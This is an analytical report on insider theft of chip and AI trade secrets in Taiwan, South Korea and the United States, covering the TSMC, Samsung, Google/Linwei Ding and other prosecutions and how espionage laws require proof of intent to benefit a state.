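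The request was also close to ordinary business. A supplier and its customer have to exchange some data about a machine's performance for the supplier to improve it. An engineer in Wu's position might have told himself that TSMC would end up with a better etching machine. Training staff to distrust strangers on LinkedIn would not have helped him much.

### Discovery and sentences

TSMC noticed unusual access to confidential files, investigated, and went to prosecutors on 8 July 2025. Investigators carried out searches and interviews between 25 and 28 July. The company has not explained exactly what alerted it. A photograph of a screen leaves no copied file for a security system to find, but someone had to log in and open each document first, and TSMC records such access.

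Several of those involved then tried to remove evidence. Chen Li-ming had deleted messages, and Chen Wei-chieh changed his phone and work computer soon after he learned of the investigation, according to a detention order from Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026). Lu Yi-yin, a senior marketing manager at Tokyo Electron Taiwan, deleted Chen Li-ming's photographs from the company's cloud storage. The files reappeared, and nobody has explained why. She reported this to her employer, which told investigators, Bruyas writes.

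In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Prosecutors had asked for 14 years for Chen Li-ming, nine for Wu and seven for Ko. Wu and Ko had confessed and obtained TSMC's written forgiveness. Chen Wei-chieh admitted copying and sending the files but denied breaking the National Security Act, and TSMC did not forgive him. On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals, making their sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Lu received a suspended ten-month sentence, which the Supreme Court later upheld, as 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案／台灣東京威力行銷主管湮滅證據 獲緩刑3年定讞* reports.

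Chen Li-ming received the longest sentence partly because the court convicted him of five separate offences. It did not punish him for one of them, which involved the 14-angstrom files, because he had named Chen Wei-chieh as his source. Without that tip, investigators might not have discovered the theft of those files, which covered TSMC's most advanced process, even though he was already in custody.

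No prosecutor alleged that Japan or any other state was behind the thefts. TSMC told the court that Tokyo Electron was a supplier, not a competitor, and that the secrets had gone no further than the Taiwanese subsidiary and its Japanese parent. Tokyo Electron denied that either company was involved as an organisation. The court held that the offence was serious because Chen had endangered the industry's competitiveness and the country's economic security by making a wider leak possible. That risk is much easier to prove than a loss. The case is strong evidence of how easily an insider's friends can obtain process secrets, but it provides no evidence about whether a state directed the thefts.

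### How Taiwan's National Security Act works

An engineer who copies secrets for a Japanese supplier can get ten years because Taiwan punishes the intention to use certain technologies abroad, whoever the user is. The law professor Chang Chung-hsin, 章 (2026), in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論*, sets out four levels of offence:

| Offence | What prosecutors must show beyond the theft | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary theft of trade secrets | Intent to profit unlawfully or to harm the owner | Trade Secrets Act |
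| Theft for use abroad | Also an intent to use the secret in a foreign country, mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau | Trade Secrets Act |
| Theft of core technology for use abroad | The same intent to use it abroad, and a secret that is national core key technology | National Security Act |
| Economic espionage | National core key technology, taken for a foreign state, a hostile force or a body that one of them controls | National Security Act |

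A national core key technology is one whose loss would significantly damage Taiwan's security, industrial competitiveness or economy. Legislators passed the rules in May 2022, but offenders could not face the new penalties until the government published its first list, which named 22 technologies, in December 2023, according to the Taipei Times (2023). Item 19 covers chip processes below 14 nanometres and the gases, chemicals and equipment they depend on. Prosecutors relied on that item against Chen Li-ming.

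In Taiwan, economic espionage carries five to 12 years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). If the offender's profit from the crime exceeds the maximum fine, a court can raise the fine to between two and ten times that profit, according to Lee and Li's *Amendments to the National Security Act and the Act Governing Relations*.

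Only ordinary theft requires a complaint from the victim. A fourth TSMC employee, surnamed Liao, had also let Chen Li-ming photograph files. Prosecutors found no intent by Liao for the files to be used abroad, and TSMC did not complain, so they closed the case. Chang thinks TSMC was probably rewarding cooperation. Companies have asked the government to require a complaint for every trade secret offence, so that they can forgive a minor participant who identifies the organiser. The government refused because it considers the national interest at stake as well as the company's.

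In 2023, prosecutor Liu Yi-chun predicted that convictions would be hard to get because the state has to prove both that the information was a trade secret and that it was core technology (Taipei Times, 2023). Prosecutors succeeded in the Tokyo Electron case, but the circumstances favoured them. Three of the four engineers confessed, the victim kept detailed records, and the 2-nanometre process was clearly on the core technology list.

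#### When the employer pays

Under the National Security Act, a company pays a fine if an employee commits one of these offences in the course of their work, unless it shows that its representative did everything possible to prevent the crime. Chang writes that prosecutors had no evidence that Tokyo Electron Taiwan took part in the thefts. They argued that it had only general rules and warnings against misusing other companies' secrets, and had taken no specific measures to prevent such misuse. Investigators also found TSMC's secrets still in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage.

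The court fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years on condition that the company pay TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million. According to 聯合新聞網's *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*, the company had admitted the offence, cooperated and settled with TSMC, and it did not appeal.

Businesses had lobbied for a narrower rule that would require prosecutors to show that a company knew about the stolen information, tolerated or intended its use, and profited, but legislators refused. The existing rule is harsh on an employer whose salesman deceived it. But the narrower rule would give companies, especially state-backed firms that hire from rivals, a strong incentive not to ask where a new recruit got his data.

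Chang observes that politicians had justified each new law by pointing to China, but the two TSMC disputes that attracted most attention in 2025 involved a Japanese partner and an American competitor, Intel. Intel had hired a retired TSMC senior vice-president. TSMC sued him, and Intel said it saw no merit in the allegations. Chang suggests that any transfer of 2-nanometre secrets to Intel could count as economic espionage, since the US government owns about 10 per cent of the company. That seems doubtful, because the act covers bodies that a foreign state set up or substantially controls, and a 10 per cent stake does not usually give an owner control.

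### The deputy manager and the "Blue Ocean Plan"

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors indicted a former TSMC deputy manager, also surnamed Chen, on a charge of trying to take core technology to China. It was Taiwan's first indictment on that charge, and prosecutors want a seven-year sentence. AsiaOne's *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employee over alleged theft of trade secrets* reports that they accuse him of copying 21 TSMC documents while he and a man from Hong Kong planned CSMAC, a semiconductor materials analysis company in China.

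This case does involve an alleged intelligence agent. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that it grew out of an inquiry into a spy network with alleged links to the Chinese military. Prosecutors identify the Hong Kong man as Ding Xiaohu, who was 69. They say he took orders from an officer of a Chinese military liaison bureau and had been visiting Taiwan as a businessman since 2018. According to 聯合新聞網's *國安首例…中共滲透 吸收台積副理竊密*, he allegedly recruited six retired or serving officers on those visits. Ding died in February 2026, before a court could reach a verdict on the spying charges.

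Ding knew little about chips, but he could offer introductions to investors. He allegedly met the manager through a mutual business friend and had a team of specialists behind him who wanted TSMC's technology and people, an arrangement much like Xu's with his university experts. The manager allegedly drew up a "Blue Ocean Plan" to build a chip industry base for China and hire Taiwanese engineers. Prosecutors say some of these engineers were to return to Taiwanese firms and send technology to the new company, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan charges ex-TSMC employee over attempted tech leak to China*.

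The documents seem to have had a modest role in this plan. According to prosecutors, the manager wanted to study them so that Chinese backers and technical experts would take him for an authority on chip processes and materials. He has said that he told colleagues he was about to change departments and needed to understand the work, and that they emailed him the files. If so, they unknowingly became sources by sharing files with a coworker, which is routine in large companies.

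The manager admits taking the documents home to study but denies giving any to Ding, according to 聯合新聞網's *意圖外流關鍵技術…涉違反國安法 台積前副理遭求處七年徒刑*. Prosecutors say TSMC discovered the copying and recovered every document. He could still be convicted if his denial is true, because the act also covers copying core technology with intent to use it in China, whether or not it gets there. But whether he passed anything on matters a great deal for assessing what China gained, which could be nothing on the prosecutors' own account. Two days after the indictment, a court ordered the manager held for three months without visitors or letters, according to CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026).

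### Raids on hidden employers

Taiwanese law makes it difficult for Chinese companies to open offices in Taiwan to recruit engineers. It bans Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including design, and requires a review in others, such as packaging. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau says that many companies evade the rules by hiding who owns them.

In March 2026 more than 185 agents searched 49 places in Taiwan and questioned 90 people about 11 Chinese firms, according to Channel NewsAsia. The agents' bureau said the firms had set up in Taiwan under the names of foreign-funded shell companies or opened offices without permission. Liao, Weng and Pan (2026) report in *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching* that the firms allegedly promised high salaries, especially to people working at the Hsinchu Science Park, where much of Taiwan's chip industry is based. Prosecutors singled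 out the chip designer SG Micro, which they said had concealed its Chinese funding and hired staff from companies in Hsinchu and central Taiwan.

In a larger operation between 13 July and 4 August, 330 of the bureau's agents searched 64 places and questioned 114 people about 17 Chinese firms, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*. The firms included ACM Research Shanghai, which makes chip equipment, and the chip designers Goke Microelectronics and Actions Technology. The bureau said Chinese companies commonly pretended to be Taiwanese or foreign and sent staff to Taiwan to recruit.

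The firms that Reuters contacted after each set of raids did not immediately reply, so the public has only the investigators' account. The inquiries also seem to extend beyond the most advanced chips. Anker makes chargers, Huaqin makes electronics, and Zhuhai CosMX makes batteries for consumer devices. Their interest in Taiwanese engineers may have little to do with a government plan for self-sufficiency in chips.

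The bureau accuses the firms of recruiting and doing business unlawfully. It has not accused them of stealing files, and a raid is not evidence that an engineer brought files to the firm. An engineer who joins a disguised Chinese firm may bring only her own skill and may not know who really employs her. The same job offer might have been legal if the firm had obtained permission.

Running an unapproved Chinese business in Taiwan carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to NT$15 million, while economic espionage carries up to 12 years. Actual sentences can be much lighter. In a separate case, the Hsinchu District Court (臺灣新竹地方法院) fined a technology company NT$500,000 for unlawful business activity after the defendants confessed. It sentenced the company's representative to six months in prison but allowed him to pay NT$1,000 a day instead, or roughly NT$180,000 in all. These sums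 are small for a firm that can afford to double an engineer's salary.

Hidden ownership does more to weaken a former employer's contracts. Taiwanese companies can forbid departing staff to join a competitor for up to two years if they specify the kinds of employer covered and pay reasonable compensation of at least half the person's monthly wage. Chang describes a TSMC purchasing manager who accepted 18 months of such payments when he left in 2016, and within five months joined the Chinese chip group Tsinghua Unigroup. TSMC found out and sued, and the court upheld the agreement. Enforcing it would have been harder if he had joined an unknown company registered in a third country.

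### South Korea: Samsung's memory process and CXMT

Liu held up South Korea's industrial technology law as a model. It goes further than Taiwan's in making unauthorised access to, or transfer of, a government-designated core technology a crime in itself. Korean prosecutors have used the country's laws mainly against people who moved to Chinese companies.

The largest group of cases concerns the Chinese memory maker CXMT. Samsung had spent about 1.6 trillion won (more than US$1 billion) developing its 10-nanometre-class DRAM. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung department head who had moved to CXMT to seven years in prison. He could appeal the first-instance judgment. In December 2025 prosecutors charged ten more people, including a former Samsung executive; five of the ten were already in custody. The prosecutors allege that these people used Samsung's process in their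 development work for CXMT.

A researcher allegedly copied Samsung's process steps by hand and took them to CXMT. Copying by hand is slow and invites mistakes, but former Samsung staff at CXMT would have understood the notes and could have spotted many of the errors. This makes the notes and the staff far more valuable together than separately.

Prosecutors say that CXMT paid another former Samsung employee about 2.9 billion won over six years, or roughly 480 million won a year, including a signing bonus and share options. High pay alone is weak evidence of theft, since CXMT would have had to offer a lot to persuade any experienced engineer to leave Samsung and move to China.

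Prosecutors estimated in December 2025 that Samsung had lost about 5 trillion won in sales during 2024 alone, and that the total harm would reach at least tens of trillions. These figures need more caution than the 1.6 trillion won that Samsung spent, because they depend on assumptions about how much CXMT would have sold without the secrets and how many of its customers would have bought from Samsung instead. CXMT had public money and years of lawful hiring, which may account for some of its sales. The prosecutors who made the estimate are also seeking heavy sentences.

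#### Choi Jin-seog and Chengdu Gaozhen

Choi Jin-seog was a senior figure at Samsung and Hynix (now SK hynix) before he went into business in China. In 2023 prosecutors charged him with using Samsung's confidential plans to try to build a copy of one of its factories in Xi'an, China. The factory was never built because the expected investment fell through. Prosecutors said Samsung lost at least 300 billion won. Choi denied the charges, and his lawyer argued that the kind of information at issue, such as clean-room design, was publicly available.

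Police arrested Choi again in September 2024 over a different venture. He had founded Chengdu Gaozhen, a memory maker, with investment from the city of Chengdu, and had hired engineers from South Korea. Police alleged that the company used Samsung's 20-nanometre DRAM technology to produce trial chips, and valued that technology at 4.3 trillion won. Samsung could have lost much less than that if Chengdu Gaozhen never sold chips in quantity.

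Choi's defence in the Xi'an case raises the hardest question about veteran engineers, which is how to separate their experience from their former employers' secrets. Someone who has spent decades planning chip factories can design another from experience, and much of it will resemble the earlier ones. To convict him, prosecutors need to identify particular documents or values that Samsung kept secret and that he could not have worked out himself. A city government that invests in such a person may be paying for his experience, Samsung's secrets or both, and may not care which.

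#### Printed pages at SK hynix

In 2022, a Chinese employee of SK hynix printed thousands of pages of technical documents shortly before she left for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. She said she had printed them to study and to hand over her work. In November 2024, a South Korean court rejected that explanation and sentenced her to 18 months in prison, a judgment that was still open to appeal. SK hynix could count the printed pages, but it had no way to measure how much she remembered from her reading during nearly a decade in the job.

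### What moved, and what could come back

In the Tokyo Electron case, TSMC's secrets were taken as photographs. At SK hynix they were taken on paper. The deputy manager allegedly took home files that colleagues had emailed him. All three methods leave traces, because somebody has to open, print or send a document on the company's own systems, and all three leave evidence that investigators can seize. Prosecutors say TSMC recovered all 21 of the deputy manager's documents. In the Tokyo Electron case, prosecutors found TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage two years after Chen Li-ming began taking photographs. Nobody can prove, however, that every digital copy has been recovered.

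Handwritten notes are harder to trace. The Samsung researcher may have been authorized to view every page he allegedly copied, and a log would record only that he viewed them. Once a factory has put the process into production, the notes no longer matter, because the knowledge is in the factory's own recipe and in the staff who run it.

The raids in Taiwan concern the hiring of engineers, as does much of the case against Chengdu Gaozhen. A court can sometimes delay an engineer's move, but it cannot order her to return her tacit knowledge, and her former employer may not find out who hired her.

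## American trials: proving that a theft served a state

Prosecutors in Taiwan can win a long sentence by proving that an engineer meant to use a listed technology abroad. Under the American offence of economic espionage, which has no such list, prosecutors have to prove that the thief intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. A thief who hopes to get rich in a country that subsidises his industry may be thinking only of himself. The outcome of Linwei Ding's case depended on whether he had that intent or knowledge.

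### Google's files and two Chinese companies

Ding moved to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and joined Google in 2019, where he worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. In May 2022 he began copying the contents of internal documents and uploading them to a personal account. Within a year he had transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors based their charges on 105 of the documents, which described how Google designs, builds and connects its AI chips.

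A Chinese start-up was already courting Ding when he began stealing Google's secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Mint names the start-up as Rongshu. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that emails from Rongshu's chief executive in June 2022 indicated that Ding was becoming its chief technology officer. He went to China that October, stayed until March 2023 and helped to raise money from investors. By then he was also founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either company, and had a former intern make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China.

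Zhisuan planned to sell a platform for training large AI models. One of its documents included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", referring to Google's system. In November 2023 Ding pitched the company in Beijing at the Demo Day of MiraclePlus, a Chinese investment firm that trains and funds start-ups, according to The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026). Google locked him out of its network after learning that he had presented publicly to investors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer.

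Most of the evidence connecting Ding to the Chinese state also comes from late 2023, when he applied to a talent programme in Shanghai. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* adds that he intended to benefit two state-controlled bodies by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom machine learning chips. According to an internal memo, Zhisuan was also marketing its services to public universities and city governments, though an AI company in China would want such customers whatever its founder thought of the government.

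### Fourteen guilty verdicts

A grand jury charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 a new indictment listed seven categories of trade secrets and charged him with both theft and economic espionage for each.

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors argued that he copied files as his business progressed. When potential investors asked for more technical detail, he uploaded more Google documents. Expert witnesses said the files would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine Google had spent more than ten years building, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

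Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, replied that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, some had no confidentiality notice, and Google had published some of the information in patents. Fondo told jurors that the government wanted them to speculate about what Ding would have done.

The jurors convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours. In that time they also had to mark on the verdict form which of the 105 documents were trade secrets he had stolen, so they can't have spent long discussing his thoughts about the Chinese government in any particular month.

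### Espionage without a government's help

Ding had tried to have the espionage charges dismissed before the trial, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft and that he had not disclosed the secrets to anyone. Judge Vince Chhabria rejected both arguments in 2025. He held that neither the text of § 1831 nor the word "espionage" in its title requires a government to take part. The thief does not have to disclose the secrets either, and the intended benefit can be strategic, tactical or reputational as well as economic.

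Chhabria let the charges go to trial because of the memo about universities and city governments. If Ding stole the files to provide services to government bodies, he intended to benefit them directly. The judge was more doubtful about two broader theories, that Ding knew of China's AI policies and that he wanted to help the country reach its goals. He said these would work only if prosecutors proved that Ding intended the theft to benefit the People's Republic, or knew it would, and not just China as a country or his own finances. He wrote that it "seems dubious" that Ding wanted to help the state, and not just himself through an opportunity it offered.

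### Intent at the time of the theft

After the verdict, Chhabria focused on the timing of the evidence. Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but the evidence of his plans to work with state bodies dated from September to December. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria told prosecutors that it was "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutor Casey Boome answered that jurors could reasonably have found that Ding had planned to work with state bodies since May 2022. Another prosecutor, Molly Priedeman, argued that the uploads and the December downloads were parts of one continuing crime, so Ding's intentions in December would also count.

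Chhabria thought Ding had completed the crime in April. He said prosecutors had never told the jury that the December downloads were themselves a theft. This might have been worth arguing, since the statute covers unauthorised copying and Ding had applied to the talent programme by December. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial with a few sentences.

On 29 June Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Earlier that month he had rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, Eslinger reports in *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (2026).

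On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. A judge can do this only if no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found that prosecutors had not linked the people Ding worked with in China to the state, or shown that Ding meant to give secrets to any official. At most, he found, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

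Someone can make money from a government and still benefit it, as when a city buys a supercomputer and gains the use of it. If prosecutors had proved that Ding planned such a sale while he was copying the files, the argument that he acted out of greed would have been a weak defence.

*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) comment that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to benefit a state. Disorganisation makes it less likely that an intelligence service was directing Ding, but a disorganised person can still intend to help a government.

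### One year less a day

Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison, according to *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026). Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. They said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that he had lost his career and might have to leave the country, and that Zhisuan was defunct.

The standard sentencing range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit. Chhabria thought that too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay a fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Mint and NDTV Profit, both relying on KQED, give the fine as $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison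 for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500.

American sentencing ranges for theft depend heavily on the loss, so Ding's low range suggests that the court attributed little or no loss to him. His sentence is also close to those of people convicted of theft but not espionage. Anthony Levandowski, who took Google's files on self-driving cars, received 18 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. A Broadcom engineer who consulted stolen secrets while working for a Chinese start-up received eight months, according to the department's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*.

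The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### Sanctions that need no foreign government

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. It had first used the act that February, against a Russian man and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

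The department said Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from "significant theft of trade secrets", according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). That test does not mention a foreign government, so the acquittal did not prevent the finding. The department's statement cited only the theft convictions and said Ding had stolen for himself and for technology companies based in China, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. The finding concerned theft on or after 5 January 2023, and Ding had by then been copying for more than half a year.

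The sanctions could affect MiraclePlus more than Zhisuan, which no longer operates. MiraclePlus was founded by Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, and has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). The sanctions may freeze its American assets and restrict its banking. The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan and says it received no warning. Ding's trial did not decide what MiraclePlus knew. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

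### Engineers who dealt with the state before they left

Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals at GE Power in New York state. (He is not the David Zheng whom Xu approached at GE Aviation.) China's Thousand Talents programme selected him in 2012. He and his nephew, Zhaoxi Zhang, founded a company in China to make seals for aircraft engines and ground-based turbines, and Zheng managed a second company in the same field. He told GE in January 2016 that he and his brothers had registered a small parts business. GE saw no immediate conflict but warned him not to use its intellectual property.

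The dates in Zheng's case are quite different from those in Ding's, because Zheng was seeking government support before and while he took the files. *United States v. Zheng* (Nardini, 2024), the opinion of the federal appeals court in New York, describes messages from 2016 about visits by local leaders and a request for 50 million yuan from a public investment fund. In January 2017 Zheng drafted a report asking officials to give special attention to his "national key technology project". Later that year he encrypted and disguised GE files, sent them to his personal email account and then to Zhang, and told Zhang to delete everything after downloading it.

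In March 2022 the jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage. It acquitted him on four other counts and could not agree on seven, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. Conspiracy is easier to prove than a completed theft because the information doesn't have to be a real trade secret if the conspirators believe it is. The jurors' disagreement about the theft conspiracy is harder to explain, but it may be relevant that this offence also requires intending or knowing that the theft will injure the owner, and Zheng had told GE that his company would never compete directly with GE Aviation.

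The appeals court upheld the conviction in August 2024. It agreed that § 1831 requires no government involvement, and wrote that "a volunteer spy is just as guilty as one recruited and handled" by a state. Zheng's wish to enrich himself did not rule out an intent to benefit China. The judges also held that jurors could have treated Zheng's own companies as foreign instrumentalities, because local governments had supported the companies and the companies' goals followed national plans. Under that interpretation, many publicly funded Chinese start-ups might qualify. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from San Francisco, does not have to follow the ruling.

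Zheng received a two-year sentence, although the sentencing guidelines recommended 63 to 78 months. That range depended far more on the intended loss of $1,058,800, which added 14 offence levels, than on the intended benefit to a foreign government, which added four.

Hao Zhang's case concerned chips. Zhang worked at Skyworks, and Wei Pang, a colleague from graduate school, worked at Avago. Both American companies made film bulk acoustic resonators, tiny filters that let a phone pick one radio signal out of many. Prosecutors said officials from Tianjin University, a public institution, met the two men in California in 2008 and agreed to help them build a factory. Zhang and Pang kept their jobs for months, then resigned in 2009 to become professors at Tianjin, which formed a joint venture with them. In 2020 Judge Edward Davila, sitting without a jury, convicted Zhang of economic espionage,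 theft of trade secrets and conspiracy, and sentenced him to 18 months. Prosecutors could point to a state partner that had joined the plan while the engineers still had access, which they could not do for the period of Ding's uploads.

### Companies that a state owns

Chinese public bodies funded Fujian Jinhua to build a memory-chip industry, so prosecutors had an obvious state beneficiary but had difficulty connecting it to the theft. In 2018 they accused Jinhua, the Taiwanese chip-maker UMC and three people of stealing DRAM secrets from the American company Micron. The three had worked at Micron's Taiwanese operation before moving to UMC, which was developing memory technology for Jinhua. One of them, Chen Zhengkun, later became Jinhua's president.

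UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to one count involving stolen trade secrets and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charge against it. Jinhua denied wrongdoing and chose a trial before a judge alone. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted the company, ruling that prosecutors had not proved it misappropriated Micron's secrets.

UMC's plea is good evidence that Micron's secrets reached UMC. But a state-backed company that buys a process from a partner may not know which parts the partner's engineers brought from their old employer, or may have deliberately avoided finding out. In either case, prosecutors in a criminal trial must prove that the company knew.

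The indictment of Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, alleged that Chinese officials had asked for the theft of a process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment, from the American chemical company DuPont. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026), prosecutors alleged that the officials enlisted Walter Liew, a California engineer, and that he recruited DuPont employees and sold the process to Pangang companies under contracts worth about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

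The companies were much harder to try. Prosecutors charged them in 2012, then spent years arguing over whether the summons had been properly delivered. The companies also claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. The Ninth Circuit rejected that claim in 2021 and a different version of it in 2025. Courts have read the immunity statute to cover a company only if a foreign government directly owns a majority of it, and China did not directly own a majority of these companies. The economic espionage law also covers companies that a government only sponsors or controls. A company's ties to a state can therefore be close enough to support an economic espionage charge without qualifying it for the state's immunity.

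The trial finally began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dismissed the charges with prejudice, so it cannot bring them again. It gave no reason, but Sidley, a law firm, points to the difficulty of proving conduct that crossed borders and went back decades. Liew's conviction still stands, but there is no verdict on what Pangang's managers or Chinese officials knew.

### The same behaviour between American rivals

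Allegations much like those against Ding have arisen between two American AI companies. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that Xuechen Li, one of xAI's first 20 hires, had downloaded xAI's entire codebase before leaving to join OpenAI that July. According to The Tech Portal (2025), xAI also alleged that OpenAI had recruited other former xAI employees, including senior finance staff, to learn about xAI's operations and data centres.

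OpenAI said it had no interest in other laboratories' trade secrets and called the suit part of Musk's harassment. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint because it did not plausibly allege misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025. The allegations against him could be true even if those against OpenAI are false, since an employee can take files that his next employer neither requested nor received.

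If xAI's account of Li is right, he took more than Ding did in at least one respect, because a codebase is a working product and Ding's files mostly described one. The case does not involve economic espionage, because the alleged beneficiary was another American company. An engineer may behave the same way in his last days at work whether his next employer is American or Chinese.

### Private ambition or service to a state

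Ding's acquittal can be read to mean that § 1831 does not cover one effective way for a state to acquire technology. A government can publish a list of what it wants, reward people who bring it and never ask how they got it. The people who respond will mostly be acting for themselves, and prosecutors will find no officer, no orders and no payment for a particular file. If Zhisuan had succeeded, Chinese universities and cities might have ended up with a copy of Google's infrastructure without any official arranging a theft.

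That concern is reasonable, but an espionage conviction isn't the only remedy. Ding went to prison for theft of trade secrets, and his sentence was short largely because the recommended range was low. Prosecutors who want longer sentences may gain more from better evidence of loss than from a wider definition of espionage.

On the opposite reading, prosecutors called an ordinary theft espionage because the thief was going to China. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* takes roughly this view, and argues that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. The sequence of charges also fits this reading, since prosecutors added economic espionage 11 months after charging Ding with theft. If a Dutch engineer stole chip designs for a Texas start-up that hoped for federal subsidies, few Americans would call her a spy for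 the United States, even though she would know that its government wanted more chip-making at home.

The second reading fits the evidence better for the months when Ding took the files. Prosecutors proved that he wanted to build a company then, but not that he had a state customer in mind. That reading fits Zheng and Hao Zhang much less well, because both were working with public bodies while they still had access to their employers' secrets. Even their convictions do not establish that a government asked for the files. An official who welcomed a promising start-up may not have known where its designs came from.

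## Counts of cases and the dispute over nationality

Trials show how a few engineers dealt with a foreign state, but not how common such dealings are. Officials and commentators usually cite totals as evidence of frequency. Some count suspicions, others count charges or convictions, and several combine insiders with outside hackers.

### Taiwan's 166 investigations

*166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Taiwan's Investigation Bureau has completed 166 investigations since 2020 of technology businesses that allegedly hid ties to China, a figure the bureau gave to the news site Rest of World. The suspected offence in these cases is running a Chinese business without a permit, not theft. Over the same period, the bureau closed 67 separate investigations into China-related theft of trade secrets in the technology sector.

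One of the 166 cases concerned an employer in Hsinchu that hired a chip designer in 2020 for $120,000 a year, about twice the industry average. He thought the company was American, but everyone else in his weekly meetings was in Nanjing. Investigators raided the office in August 2021. The designs he had been sending to China were his own work for the company.

Rest of World found court records for 36 of the ownership cases, and all 36 had ended in convictions. These records don't establish a conviction rate of 36 out of 166, because Taiwanese cases become public only at judgment. Some of the rest may still be in court, and prosecutors may have dropped others. None of these figures measures how many insiders passed on secrets.

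Prosecutors also find some offences much easier to prove than others. The Hsinchu office prosecutes about 70 per cent of its cases of unapproved Chinese businesses, which depend simply on whether a permit exists, but only about 20 per cent of its trade secret cases.

Even the number of raids is uncertain. Edwards writes that the bureau raided 100 companies in 2021. But in April 2022, the Taipei Times (2022) quoted a senior official who said the bureau was investigating about 100 companies and had raided another 27 or questioned their owners. The two accounts may define a raid differently. The bureau has continued its raids in 2026, but it has not released enough detail to show whether the decline since 2021 is due to fewer violations or because the bureau is searching less.

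### South Korea's three counts

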